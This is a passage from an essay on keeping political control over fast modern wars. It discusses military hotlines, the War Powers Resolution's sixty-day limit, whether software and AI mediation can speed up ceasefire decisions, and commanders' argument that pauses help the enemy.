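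Governments disagree about what led to the call. Trump announced the ceasefire before either India or Pakistan did and said it followed a long night of American mediation. Vance and Rubio had been phoning leaders in both countries. Pakistan thanked Trump and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. India insists that the two armies arranged the ceasefire directly after Pakistan asked to stop fighting, and Narendra Modi, its prime minister, told Trump so in June.

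Each account suits the government that gives it, since India has long refused outside mediation over Kashmir and Pakistan has long wanted it. Both could be partly true, because American pressure may have persuaded leaders to stop while the two officers arranged how. In either case, the telephone link was useful once both governments wanted a ceasefire, but it had not led them to want one on 7 May. It didn't produce a settlement either. Rubio announced that the two countries would hold talks on a broad range of issues, but India denied having agreed to that and kept its suspension of a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers in force.

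A direct line can also go unanswered. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China may have been showing its displeasure, or its officials may not have had instructions, and Washington could not tell which.

The directors' call in May 2025 came 85 minutes before the ceasefire was due to start, which gave both armies time to pass the order down. At the average rate of the American campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, a force would strike about 20 targets in that time. Governments with faster forces would therefore need to agree beforehand on what the machines do between a call and the ceasefire, such as firing only at incoming weapons. A hotline would also be more useful if officers had tested how quickly a stop order reaches every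 system, including those out of radio contact.

### A sixty-day clock

The War Powers Resolution limits how long a US president can keep forces in hostilities without approval from Congress. Congress passed it in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, after years of war in Vietnam. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. Sixty days after that report is due, the president must end their involvement unless Congress has authorised it or extended the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days if that is necessary to withdraw the troops safely.

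As with Directive 3000.09, the clever part is the default, because the war has to stop unless its supporters win a vote to continue it. Israel's cabinet had the opposite default in June 1967, once Dayan had ordered an advance.

Presidents have usually avoided the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline by arguing that it did not apply. When American ships fought Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration treated the clashes as separate incidents. Bill Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the 78-day air war over Kosovo by funding it. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration said that bombing Libya did not amount to "hostilities" because it involved no American ground troops and little risk to American lives. Courts have generally declined to settle such disputes.

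After the attack of 28 February 2026, the 60-day limit fell on 1 May. Both houses of Congress voted down early attempts to stop the war. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 1 May Trump told Congress that the hostilities had ended. American ships were still blockading Iran's ports, which his critics considered an act of war. Heavy bombing resumed in July and lasted about two weeks, and the lighter fighting since July has gone on for much longer than 60 days. A president who counts each lull as the end of one war and each renewal as the start of another may never reach the limit.

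The War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit would have suited a fast war badly even if the president had followed the law to the letter. Congress wrote it with Vietnam in mind. The main air campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, and American troops took Baghdad in 21. By the time the limit expires, the deaths from such a campaign have already happened and the country is committed to whatever follows.

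A shorter deadline would help, but it may be better to tie fresh decisions to events than to dates. A government could require a new cabinet decision before its forces attack another country, try to kill an enemy leader or pursue an aim that was not in the original order. It could also require one when the forces have achieved their original aim, because demands tend to grow after success. Such a rule could still fail. On the morning of 9 June 1967, Israel's ministers learned that Dayan had ordered the attack on Syria without their approval, and they let it go ahead. Requiring a decision gives ministers a chance to object, but they also need a policy to compare the attack with and somebody willing to argue for that policy.

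### Could software speed up politics?

If military operations move too fast for political leaders to control, one option is to help those leaders work faster. Software can translate proposals, check a draft against earlier offers, and calculate within seconds the effects of moving a border. A cabinet could use it on the first day of a war to prepare several possible ceasefires, work that Iklé complained nobody did.

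The idea is older than language models. In November 1995 the governments fighting over Bosnia met at an American air base in Dayton, Ohio. One dispute was over a road to Goražde, a mostly Muslim town surrounded by Serb-held land. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, offered a very narrow corridor for it. American officers showed him the terrain in three dimensions on a computer, and he agreed to widen the corridor after seeing the hills. He was furious when he later learned that such concessions had given the other side 55% of Bosnia instead of the agreed 51%, and the talks nearly collapsed over the difference.

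The computer shortened an argument about hills, but an agreement made before the conference did more to produce a settlement. In August the Bosnian Serb leaders had signed a paper giving Milošević the deciding vote on their joint delegation. They protested when they saw the final map, but he could accept it without their consent.

AI mediation has shown encouraging results in narrow experiments. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a language model that read the opinions of small groups of British people about public policy, drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, and revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But unlike leaders in a war, the participants didn't command armies or have to justify a compromise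 to voters and allies.

In late 2020 the United Nations mission in Libya questioned about a thousand Libyans at a time online, using a program that sorted and summarised their answers as they came in. That autumn Libyan delegates agreed to hold national elections in December 2021. Rival politicians then failed to agree on the rules or on who could stand, and the elections did not take place. The program helped mediators learn quickly what many people wanted, but it gave them no way to make those with power allow it.

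These cases support the main objection to faster political decision-making, which is that software speeds up analysis but not consent. A minister may understand an offer in ten minutes and still need a week to persuade a coalition partner. France could not cede Alsace in 1871 until it had elected an assembly, and faster analysis could not have replaced that assembly's authority. Some delay is also useful, because a leader who accepts a painful deal overnight may find that his party or army does not consider itself bound by it.

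Faster analysis can even remove ambiguity that negotiators need. In June 2026, a program might have detected at once that Iran and the United States understood "reopening" the Strait of Hormuz differently, which would have been useful to know. But diplomats sometimes leave a phrase vague because the parties would not sign a precise one. Resolution 242, for example, might have failed in the Security Council if it had listed the territories Israel captured in 1967.

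Nobody has yet shown that AI support has shortened a war. In simulated crises, language models often gave different answers when researchers repeated the same question, so it is hard to predict which way their advice would push leaders. A government would be safer using them to find gaps in an agreement than asking them whether to sign it.

### The argument that any pause helps the enemy

Commanders have a serious objection to most of these proposals. An army that stops loses momentum and gives its enemy time to bring up reserves or hide what remains. Min's data on two centuries of wars support this objection. He found that after failed talks, fighting tended to shift in favour of the state that had been attacked. North Vietnam made good use of the pauses in American bombing. If only one side accepts reviews and checkpoints, the other may win, and in his strategy of January 2026 Hegseth concluded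 that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

This is a strong argument against stopping at random in the middle of a battle. It is much weaker against political control of aims and of the decision to stop, because most engagements don't need a political decision. A ship's defences can shoot down incoming missiles as fast as the software allows. No minister could add anything useful in those few seconds, and destroying a missile rarely changes a war's aims. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting from its senior review certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

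Few decisions change a war. Suppose ministers had reserved 20 such decisions for themselves during the 38 days of bombing in Iran and had taken six hours over each. They would have deliberated for 120 hours but delayed only those 20 actions, and the staff could have kept striking the other 13,000 or so targets. The delay would do some harm, but far less than slowing the whole campaign to the pace of a cabinet.

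The reply is less convincing for opportunities that are both political and brief. An enemy leader's meeting may end within six hours. Israel would probably not have taken the Golan Heights if Dayan had waited for the cabinet to agree. A government can get around part of this problem by deciding early. It can settle whether it wants the enemy's leader dead, and whom it would then expect to negotiate with, weeks before anyone finds out where he is. It will still miss some chances it hadn't thought about, and it has to accept those losses to keep control.

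Military and political decisions are also harder to separate than the arithmetic implies. The politically damaging strike on the school at Minab probably began as a routine entry on a target list, so reserving certain decisions for ministers would not have caught it. Checking the age of the targeting data might have, and military staff can do that before the war starts, when a day's delay does not help the enemy.
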